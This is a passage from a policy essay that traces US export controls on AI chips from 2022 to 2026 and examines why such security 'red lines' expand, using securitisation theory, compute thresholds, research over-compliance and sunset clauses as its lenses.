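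The rule also restricted equipment and American help for Chinese factories making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which called the changes "targeted updates". The bureau also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

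The stated reasons for the controls were military modernisation and human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to monitor its citizens, and that its policy of fusing civil and military research made it harder to tell which items would end up in weapons. The chip rule therefore covered every buyer in China, though it applied to a small number of products. The bureau also asked the public whether to broaden the chip controls.

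Nvidia soon sold China modified chips, such as the A800, that had slower links and so needed no licence. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that this stopped buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. A chip with a score of only 1,600 could need a licence if its performance density was high enough.

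The 2023 rules also covered more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse licences for all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and for Macau. It also required licences for some other countries, mainly to see whether anyone was diverting chips, but would normally grant them. Companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever they operated. The bureau said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it wanted to "close loopholes", and it added 13 organisations involved in Chinese chip development to the Entity List.

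Some of the changes narrowed the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to 43 public comments on the first rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter warned that the rule was so complex that companies would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate trade. The bureau disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations, replaced a catch-all for other products with nine specific categories, and exempted chips for consumer uses.

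### A rule for the whole world

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The memory threshold was two gigabytes a second for each square millimetre, low enough to cover every type then in production. The memory controls applied to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Commerce Department also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Its stated aim was to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for military use.

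Six weeks later, the administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered some closed models' weights, which developers keep private, if training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and give access to countries and organisations that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

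Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that until then it was unclear which of the parts restating older guidance still applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to clarify that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences under the 2023 rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

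### The reversals of 2025

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay below the 2023 thresholds. It turned out to be good at inference (running a model after training), which was becoming a larger part of AI work. In April 2025 the bureau told Nvidia and two other American chipmakers by letter that they now needed licences for chips they had been free to sell. Later that year Trump allowed H20 sales again, under an agreement that gave the US government a share of Nvidia's revenue.

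On 29 September 2025 the bureau issued its rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms or by firms on a separate list of military users. Previously, exporters could treat a subsidiary as legally distinct from its listed owner, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts ‘50% Rule’* (2025). The new rule applied in every foreign country and required exporters to investigate who owned their customers. The bureau intended it to match the Treasury's sanctions rules, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*.

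Ten days later, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump and Xi then reached a trade deal. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that, under the deal, Washington suspended the ownership rule and Beijing suspended its October controls. The American suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to end on 9 November 2026.

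### The H200 and remote access

In January 2026 the bureau loosened its policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now considers applications case by case, where previously it would have refused most of them. A chip qualifies for this review if its performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

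The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions on chip sales to China. Shipments cannot exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, and the sales must not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Tang and Tran point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

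The stated reason was to preserve the security benefits of American leadership in AI. The rule kept the policy of refusing licences to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 limits this, and also covers companies from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre needs a licence once it gives these companies access to chips with a combined performance score of more than 12 million, equal to 2,500 chips that each score 4,800. Data centres that operate as a single network count together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

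The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls". It says that Chinese companies could otherwise use rented chips to train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

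| Date | What changed | Main threshold | Where it applied | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Chip score of 4,800 and fast links | China | Original line |
| October 2023 | Chips with slower links, dense smaller chips, Chinese-owned companies abroad | Score of 4,800, or less for dense chips | 22 embargoed countries and Macau, with easier terms for some others | Mostly closed loopholes |
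| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory | Mainly China | Same purpose, more items |
| January 2025 | Worldwide chip licensing and some model weights | 10<sup>26</sup> training operations for models | Worldwide | New purpose, never enforced |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and similar chips | Set by letters to companies | China | New view of the risk, later reversed |
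| September 2025 | Companies that listed firms own | Half ownership | Any foreign country | Closed a loophole, then suspended |
| January 2026 | Possible licences for the H200 | Score below 21,000 | China and Macau | Loosened |
| November 2026 | Remote access, and exports to five more countries | Combined score of 12 million for data centres | Data centres worldwide, plus the five countries | Mostly closed a loophole |

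The growth is easiest to measure by counting countries. The first chip rule required licences for exports to one country. A year later the policy of refusing licences covered 22 countries and Macau, and in January 2025 the rules covered the whole world on paper. The number of organisations affected is harder to measure, because the government adds companies to the Entity List for many reasons besides AI. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the list since 2022.

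The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips. In 2023, the lowest score at which a chip could need a licence fell from 4,800 to 1,600. But the January 2026 rule allowed the bureau to approve chips scoring more than four times the original threshold. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimate that the rule could let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

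### Repairing the line or moving it

A change closes a loophole if it stops the same buyers from getting the same capability by another route. The 2023 change to the chip test clearly did that, because the A800 had given Chinese developers much of what the first rule tried to deny them. The remote-access rule mostly does so too, since a developer can train a model as well on a rented chip as on its own.

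The November rule also sensibly exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. But the licence requirement for the five added countries also covers buyers who have nothing to do with the loophole. A Brazilian university with no Chinese partners, for example, may now need a licence for its own chips because other people in Brazil might divert theirs.

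The December 2024 controls are harder to classify. Memory alone does not run an AI model, but China cannot make competitive AI chips without it. The controls had the same purpose as the first rule, which was also meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking, but they applied a step further up the supply chain, to products with more ordinary uses.

The diffusion rule had a new purpose, which was to have Washington decide how much AI computing power most countries could import and on what security conditions. The rule was also partly meant to prevent diversion of chips to China, but that aim alone would not have required a worldwide system or a control on model weights.

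That idea returned in another form in June 2026, when the bureau ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first US use of export controls on an AI model. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed the order for Fable 5. The order may have been a reasonable response to a dangerous flaw, but it applied to British and Japanese users as much as Chinese ones, and had little to do with the 2022 case for restricting chips.

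### Did the yard outgrow its purpose?

In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo argues that the restricted area kept growing as technology improved because officials never settled what "advanced" meant. The 2022 rule set its threshold at 16 and 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. He also says that the government never compared the controls' costs with their benefits, and cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found significant costs for the American firms whose technology the controls protect.

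He blames the US controls for China's retaliation, including export licensing for seven rare earths in April 2025 and broader export restrictions that October. He also blames them for China's stronger push for self-sufficiency, because Chinese factories that could not buy American equipment became customers for Chinese suppliers.

The evidence that China was retaliating against US export controls is stronger for October than for April. China announced the April licences two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so chip controls were probably not the main trigger. The October controls came soon after the ownership rule, and the two governments suspended both measures together.

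The Asia Society, which published Triolo's essay, also published a reply arguing that the controls work. China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so American controls did not create that ambition. The reply cites estimates that SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, pays 40 to 50 per cent more than Taiwan's TSMC for a comparable process and gets about a third as many usable chips. As a sign of shortage, it also notes that Zhipu, a leading laboratory, had to cap daily registrations for its coding product at a fifth of their earlier level after releasing its GLM-4.7 model.

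On this view the yard is about the right size, but "the fence is too short". The reply cites a US indictment over $2.5 billion in diverted goods, in which relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse was enough to defeat the checks. It favours technology that verifies a chip's location, which could make it safer to relax licensing for other countries.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the policy of denial has failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Chinese developers can use better methods to get more out of their chips and still not have enough. Luong describes laboratories innovating near the frontier despite that shortage, which is consistent with both accounts.

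Both sides also use Chinese demand for the H200 as evidence. One side argues that Chinese companies would have little need for a chip a generation behind the best if the controls had little effect. The other argues that if the controls were the main obstacle, sales should have risen quickly once Washington relaxed them. Triolo reports that the bureau had approved no exports by late February 2026 and blames the conditions, some of which Beijing was unlikely to let its companies accept. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively and sometimes requiring buyers to take Chinese chips as well. In July, Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that Beijing had discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, even though the chip outperformed the Chinese ones available to them.

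Weak sales are a poor measure of how much Chinese developers want the chip, because their government is holding back their purchases. But weak sales undermine the argument that selling the chip would keep China dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales would temporarily ease China's shortage without changing its plan to replace American chips.

The defenders have the better evidence that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, but most of it concerns commercial competition, such as whether a Chinese company can serve enough customers. The Asia Society reply argues for keeping the controls until American chips and software are established in global markets. That may be a legitimate aim, but the bureau justified the 2022 rule by citing concerns about weapons and surveillance. A defence based on market share therefore gives some support to Triolo's claim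 that the controls' purpose has changed.

### Where trade bargaining moved the line

Some of these changes followed new information about risk. In 2023, officials saw how Nvidia had redesigned its chips, and in 2025 they had reason to think inference mattered more than they had assumed.

The suspension of the ownership rule in November 2025 had no such basis, because listed companies were no less able to buy through subsidiaries than before. The United States gave up the security control for a year in return for relief from China on rare earths. It may have needed the metals badly enough to justify the exchange, but a restriction that a rival can get lifted by offering concessions is not a red line.

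The H200 decision mixed security and commercial considerations. Supporters could argue on grounds of risk that the chip was at least 18 months behind the best American ones. But the conditions protect American customers' supplies as well as security, and the government earns a tariff on each sale. Trump decided in December 2025 to allow the sales, and the January rule that put the decision into effect included no new assessment of what Chinese buyers could do with the chip.

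Politics also affected the timing of the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on the risks of rented computing power in October 2023, three years before it acted. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

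The Treasury tightened the chip rules even though its secretary had just been promoting talks with China on AI risk, so Washington does not always give them up for better relations. But Beijing had already seen Washington suspend a security control within six weeks of introducing it, in response to a threat to rare earth supplies.

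## Why red lines expand

Trade bargaining both tightened and loosened the chip controls, but most other pressures expand red lines. Some do so even when the risk has not changed, and they affect rules for talks as much as rules for trade.

### Declaring a threat

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat a matter as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), someone with authority, such as a minister, declares a threat to the survival of something people value. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker may take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as using special powers or force. If the audience rejects it, the declaration remains only a "securitising move",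 according to E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*.

The theory explains how people come to see something as a threat, whether or not the danger is real. Traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorist attacks, but governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance.

In American AI policy, company executives as well as politicians have declared the threat. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the same argument to seek defence contracts and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

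Politicians have used competition with China to argue for a wide range of policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes hearings in which Republicans cited it in favour of coal power, faster permits and environmental waivers for mineral refineries, while a Democrat used it to call for tighter chip controls. Because the argument can support all of these policies, officials can't use it to decide where any of them should stop.

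A policy's wording gives some indication of how far it may spread. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 American texts by theme and distinguished threat language, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy, from risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, 10.7 per cent of the codings concerned militarisation and 3.3 per cent regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.6 per cent concerned militarisation and 20.3 per cent regulation. A sample of 25 texts can't represent a whole government.

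An official can check a proposed red line by swapping a different item into its justification. If the justification for excluding "cyberattack tests" works just as well for "incident definitions", it describes a rival without identifying a harm, and someone can use it to exclude almost anything.

Threat language does not always end cooperation. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), but by November he was promoting the new dialogue. Treating a danger as a national security matter can even help other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-designed biological weapons and requires its developers to add safeguards, which also protect people abroad.

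### Who gets the blame

An official who approves an exchange that leaks can expect an inquiry, but one who refuses a useful exchange usually hears nothing more about it, because nobody knows what it would have produced.

Suppose an official has to approve or refuse 100 similar exchanges with Chinese counterparts. Each has a 30 per cent chance of producing something worth 10 points to the country, such as an early warning of a dangerous flaw, and a 2 per cent chance of a leak that does the country 50 points of harm. The official gets no credit for a success but takes the full blame for a leak.

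| Expected value of one exchange (invented figures) | For the country | For the official |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 30% × 10 = 3 | 0 |
| Harm | 2% × 50 = 1 | 2% × 50 = 1 |
| Result | +2 | −1 |

If the official approves all 100, the country can expect to gain 200 points, even allowing for about two leaks, but the official does best by refusing every one.

An official who gets a little credit for good exchanges but all of the blame for bad ones will still refuse some exchanges whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. If the official receives a tenth of the credit, the expected benefit must be more than ten times the expected harm to win approval. Adding reviewers makes refusal even more likely. If five offices must all agree, and each independently approves 80 per cent of proposals, only about a third will be approved.

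Refusal is sometimes right for the country too. If a leak in the example did 500 points of harm, the expected harm would be 10 points and the benefit still only 3. Those numbers might fit an exchange of weapons test questions, but not a conversation about reporting deadlines.

Unequal blame also makes red lines expand over time, because a leak gives officials a reason to add a rule, while a missed warning rarely gives them a reason to remove one. The imbalance is easiest to see in written refusals, which describe in detail what might leak but leave out what the country loses by staying away. Politicians can encourage this one-sided reasoning. In March 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of a bill on chip security that giving China "any advantage in this whatsoever is nonsensical". Applying that standard to safety talks would mean refusing every exchange from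 which China gained, however much more the United States gained.

### Fixed thresholds on a moving technology

A red line set at a fixed number can cover more and more models without anyone changing it. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 to 20 months. Ordinary models will soon exceed a threshold that only the largest exceed today.

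*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations and the diffusion rule's 10<sup>26</sup>. It projects the total computing power available for AI, estimates the share that would go to training, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, and the yearly increases are the differences between those medians.

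| Year | Total above 10<sup>25</sup> by year's end | Added that year | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> by year's end | Added that year | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 34 | 15 |

The fixed thresholds cover more new models every year, while a threshold set relative to the largest model covers about 15 every year because it rises with that model's size.

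The forecasts are uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent range for the lower threshold in 2028 is 103 to 306 models. When they applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within the ranges it produced. They used a list of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

A fixed threshold like the EU's can also fall far behind the largest models. The largest 2024 model in the dataset used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the threshold. If that figure kept growing four to five times a year, the largest model in 2028 would use roughly 1,000 to 2,400 times the threshold.

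Kumar and Manning point out that the better kind of threshold depends on the harm. If a government wants to protect its lead, a relative threshold makes sense because it stops covering older models that no longer provide one. But a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028. By then the largest models might use 16 to 25 times as much computing power, and a threshold set within a factor of ten of theirs would no longer cover the older model. A fixed threshold suits that danger better, although the government may need more staff to handle all the models it covers.

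A relative threshold is also harder to apply because it depends on how much computing power the largest model used, which the developer may keep secret.

Officials can check whether a red line has expanded by comparing how many things it covers now with how many it covered when they wrote it. If the number has tripled but the text hasn't changed, they have expanded the line without deciding to.

### Avoiding what is still legal

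Universities and companies often avoid more than a rule forbids, because they can lose a great deal by misjudging where the line is and usually lose little by staying away. American engineers, for example, held back more than the rules required at standards meetings that Huawei attended.

Researchers have studied this kind of over-compliance most closely with the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to early 2022 to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the cases involved scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese positions or income while receiving federal grants. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began asking universities about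 undisclosed foreign support. Neither programme banned research with Chinese colleagues.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. One of those prosecuted was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later, but by then Chen's laboratory had closed and the research group had dispersed.

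Joint publications by American and Chinese scientists began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, and fell more than China's joint work with the EU, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, cited by Aghion and colleagues, 16 per cent of those who had done research involving China in the previous three years had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, which 61 per cent gave, was to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

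Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. They measured how the gap changed after 2018, which helps to separate the effect of the investigations from changes that affected both groups. The scientists with collaborators in China published 2.1 per cent fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and citations to their work fell by 10.1 per cent.

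Over-compliance accounts for only part of that loss. The 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed also described losing NIH money and having fewer Chinese students. But several said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues and had moved to other topics, which reduced their productivity.

**Output in China.** Aghion and colleagues used a similar design to compare Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans. Citations to the first group fell by 6 per cent, and their papers in top journals by about 9 per cent. By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 72,000, though their total output fell by only 4 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain because another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller one.

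Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track Chinese-origin scientists who moved from the United States back to China. By 2018, the number moving each year was already three to five times its 2005–2010 level. It then rose faster, to five or six times that level by 2021, except in the life sciences. The China Initiative can therefore explain only part of the increase. Very few of the Chinese-origin scientists in the United States have left.

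In a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities, Xie and colleagues found that 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The respondents were volunteers, recruited with help from an advocacy group, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the effect, but the reasons respondents gave are still informative. Among the 445 who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Computer scientists and engineers, whose fields include much of AI research, were among the most likely to want to avoid the grants.

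*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found effects on people whom no rule had excluded. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely, relative to other students, to enrol in an American doctoral programme. Those who enrolled became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. The same pattern appeared among ethnically Chinese students who did not come from China. The decline began before the China Initiative, so general hostility must have contributed, and ending the initiative would not necessarily reverse the decline.

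*Pandora's Box* records that the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had the "unintended consequences" of making Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers feel targeted. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) takes a more favourable view. Its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* treats the fall in joint research as a sign that policies against Chinese exploitation of foreign research are having an effect. The publication figures fit either view, because they don't distinguish projects that would have leaked secrets from harmless ones.

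A red line expands in practice when a researcher drops a project because of a rule that doesn't cover it. Nobody in government made that decision, so nobody there is likely to review it. Talking to researchers who have dropped projects is a useful way to find these cases.

### Answering one exclusion with another

Each government also reacts to the other's restrictions. When a state restricts something to protect itself, its rival may see the move as hostile and add restrictions of its own, which can leave both less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The clearest recent case is China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, which came ten days after the American ownership rule.

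Mirroring is harder to prove in science. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 the share of references in Chinese papers to recent American work fell by 10 to 12 per cent, while American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before. China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 included a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have no separate section on it. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, cautions that this does not mean cooperation has become unimportant to Beijing. The share of Chinese papers with no foreign author rose from 77 per cent in 2018 to about 82 per cent in 2025, according to *The Securitization of Science* (2026). That could be a reaction to American policy, but China has also become much better at doing research alone.

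Statements meant for a domestic audience can have the same effect as restrictions. Washington's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai shortly after its release, a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Transformer.

The Chinese government complains that the United States stretches national security to cover ordinary economic competition, and Chinese scholars make a similar case. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that many in China believe American security language hides an intention to contain the country's development. An essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that "excessive securitisation of technology"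 deepens mistrust and makes safety cooperation politically difficult.

The complaint has some merit when American lawmakers use the AI race to argue for coal. But it could also be made about several Chinese measures, including the export catalogue's broad entry on recommendation technology and the loosely defined category of "work secrets".

The Chinese concept of security is also broad. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which words appear near each other in policy texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was linked to more terms than any other word was, and it was most closely associated with "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness". Word associations don't show how officials apply a rule, but a government that counts social stability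 as part of AI security has grounds for restricting many subjects.

It is hard to say who started this. Flynn and colleagues attribute most of the change after 2016 to American policy, but they note that many American measures were responses to forced technology transfer and corporate espionage by China.

Retaliation can work, as it did when Washington suspended the ownership rule, but it doesn't show that the newly restricted item is dangerous. Officials should suspect mirroring when a restriction soon follows one from the other side and covers something unrelated, or when the announcement is more about the rival's behaviour than about the item.

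### Testing whether an expansion is justified

Red lines sometimes expand for good reason. The leading models' offensive cyber abilities jumped in 2026, so a line that suited the models of 2024 could now be too narrow. Buyers also find ways around rules, as Chinese companies did with redesigned and rented chips. Even the China Initiative responded to a real problem, since the Justice Department found some connection to China in about 60 per cent of trade-secret theft cases.

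Officials who want to widen a line should therefore be able to answer three questions:

- What new harm would the wider line prevent?
- What is the evidence for that harm?
- What would lead them to reverse the change?

A good answer to the first question is something that someone could do with the excluded item but can't do now. "China would benefit" does not answer the question, because China benefits from most cooperation, including the kind that makes Americans safer. A test result is enough evidence, even without an accident, and waiting for more would be reckless if the danger is severe.

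Officials who have no real concern about risk will find the question about reversal the hardest to answer. Suppose officials want to add simulated power-station networks to the red line on cyberattack tests because a new model has learned to attack them. They could agree to remove the networks once equally good ones are public. If they would reverse the change only when China stopped being a rival, the restriction is aimed at China rather than at the networks.

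The China Initiative's original purpose passes the first two questions, because trade-secret theft is a specific harm and there was evidence of it. The answers became weaker as prosecutors turned to cases about disclosure forms. Undisclosed foreign funding can hide a conflict of interest, but that is a different harm from espionage and might have called for a different remedy. The initiative also seems to have had no agreed condition for ending it. The Justice Department dropped the name after scientists and civil rights groups criticised it for ethnic profiling, but Xie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its operations had continued.

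A red line can expand without anyone deciding to expand it, because more models come to meet a threshold or because researchers abandon projects that the rules allow. Officials can still ask whether they would restrict the additional models today if they had to list each one by name, and whether they would have banned the abandoned projects. If the answer to either question is no, the line now covers more than its purpose requires, even though everyone has followed the rules.

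Officials can answer dishonestly. Some of the evidence will be secret, so someone with clearance who did not propose the change has to examine it. The answers also don't settle whether the harm outweighs what the country would lose by refusing to cooperate. In an emergency, officials may have to widen the line first and answer the questions a few weeks later.

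## Safeguards that keep a red line narrow

Officials who widen a red line in an emergency and promise to justify it later have little reason to keep the promise. Governments have tried to make them keep it with expiry dates, duties to give reasons, outside reviewers and written exemptions. Each of these safeguards has worked at least once. Each has also failed, usually because officials could use another power instead.

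### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. American export controls had one for most of their history. Congress wrote the Export Control Act of 1949 to expire in 1951, then renewed it almost unchanged for nearly 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). In the late 1970s Congress began to miss the renewal deadlines, and each time the president kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The controls relied on those powers from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001.

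In August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the expiry of the export law, and presidents then extended the emergency every year. Trump's *Notice—Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018) says the emergency must continue because Congress "has not renewed" the act. Five days later Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act. The old law's deadline was meant to make Congress reconsider the controls, but Congress went 24 years without a decision and then passed this replacement, which has no expiry date.

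Emergency powers also lapse each year unless renewed, but a president can renew them by issuing a brief notice. By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the main law on economic emergencies, and 39 were still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade.

Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. It is part of yearly spending laws, so Congress has to pass it again each time, and it has never lapsed. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) is section 526 of a spending bill. The House passed the package containing it by 397 votes to 28 in January 2026, and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. A member who wanted to end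 the amendment would have had to vote against the budgets of several departments.

*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?*, a debate (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), traces the amendment to a quarrel between Representative Frank Wolf and the Obama administration over contacts with China. Wolf also objected to China's human rights record. Dan Hart, a space industry executive, argues that the amendment neither improved that record nor slowed the Chinese space programme. China now has its own space station. Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, replies that the amendment guards against excessive optimism about what cooperation can achieve. Congress could have weighed these arguments at any renewal but was never required to.

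A long-standing rule can also become a model for new ones. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed barring the use of federal research grants for collaboration with a range of countries, and cited the Wolf Amendment as an example. In *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, Zhang (2026) points out that the two have little in common, since the amendment covers bilateral work with one country, while the proposal also covers multinational projects and many more countries.

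An expiry date forced a change in American surveillance law. The National Security Agency had used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection.

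In that renewal, unlike the others, members had independent evidence of what the programme had achieved before they voted, and the government had no accepted way to continue it after the law expired. Public anger over Edward Snowden's disclosures also helped. Drafters cannot arrange such anger, but they can require a separate decision on each red line, with a record of results published beforehand, and forbid officials to reimpose an expired line under another power.

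Letting a red line lapse is risky when it protects something nobody can take back once it is shared, though a restriction on subjects of conversation can safely lapse. If the rule on cyberattack tests expired because someone missed the 1 June 2027 review deadline, an official could give away a simulated network. For material of that kind, it would be better to keep the restriction but send every refusal up to the Commerce Secretary until someone completes the review, which would give the secretary a reason to get it finished soon.

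### Duties to give reasons and remove items

In 1969, Congress tried to make officials justify export restrictions. They had to report their reasons to Congress if they restricted goods that buyers could get from other countries, and tell the exporter why if they refused a licence.

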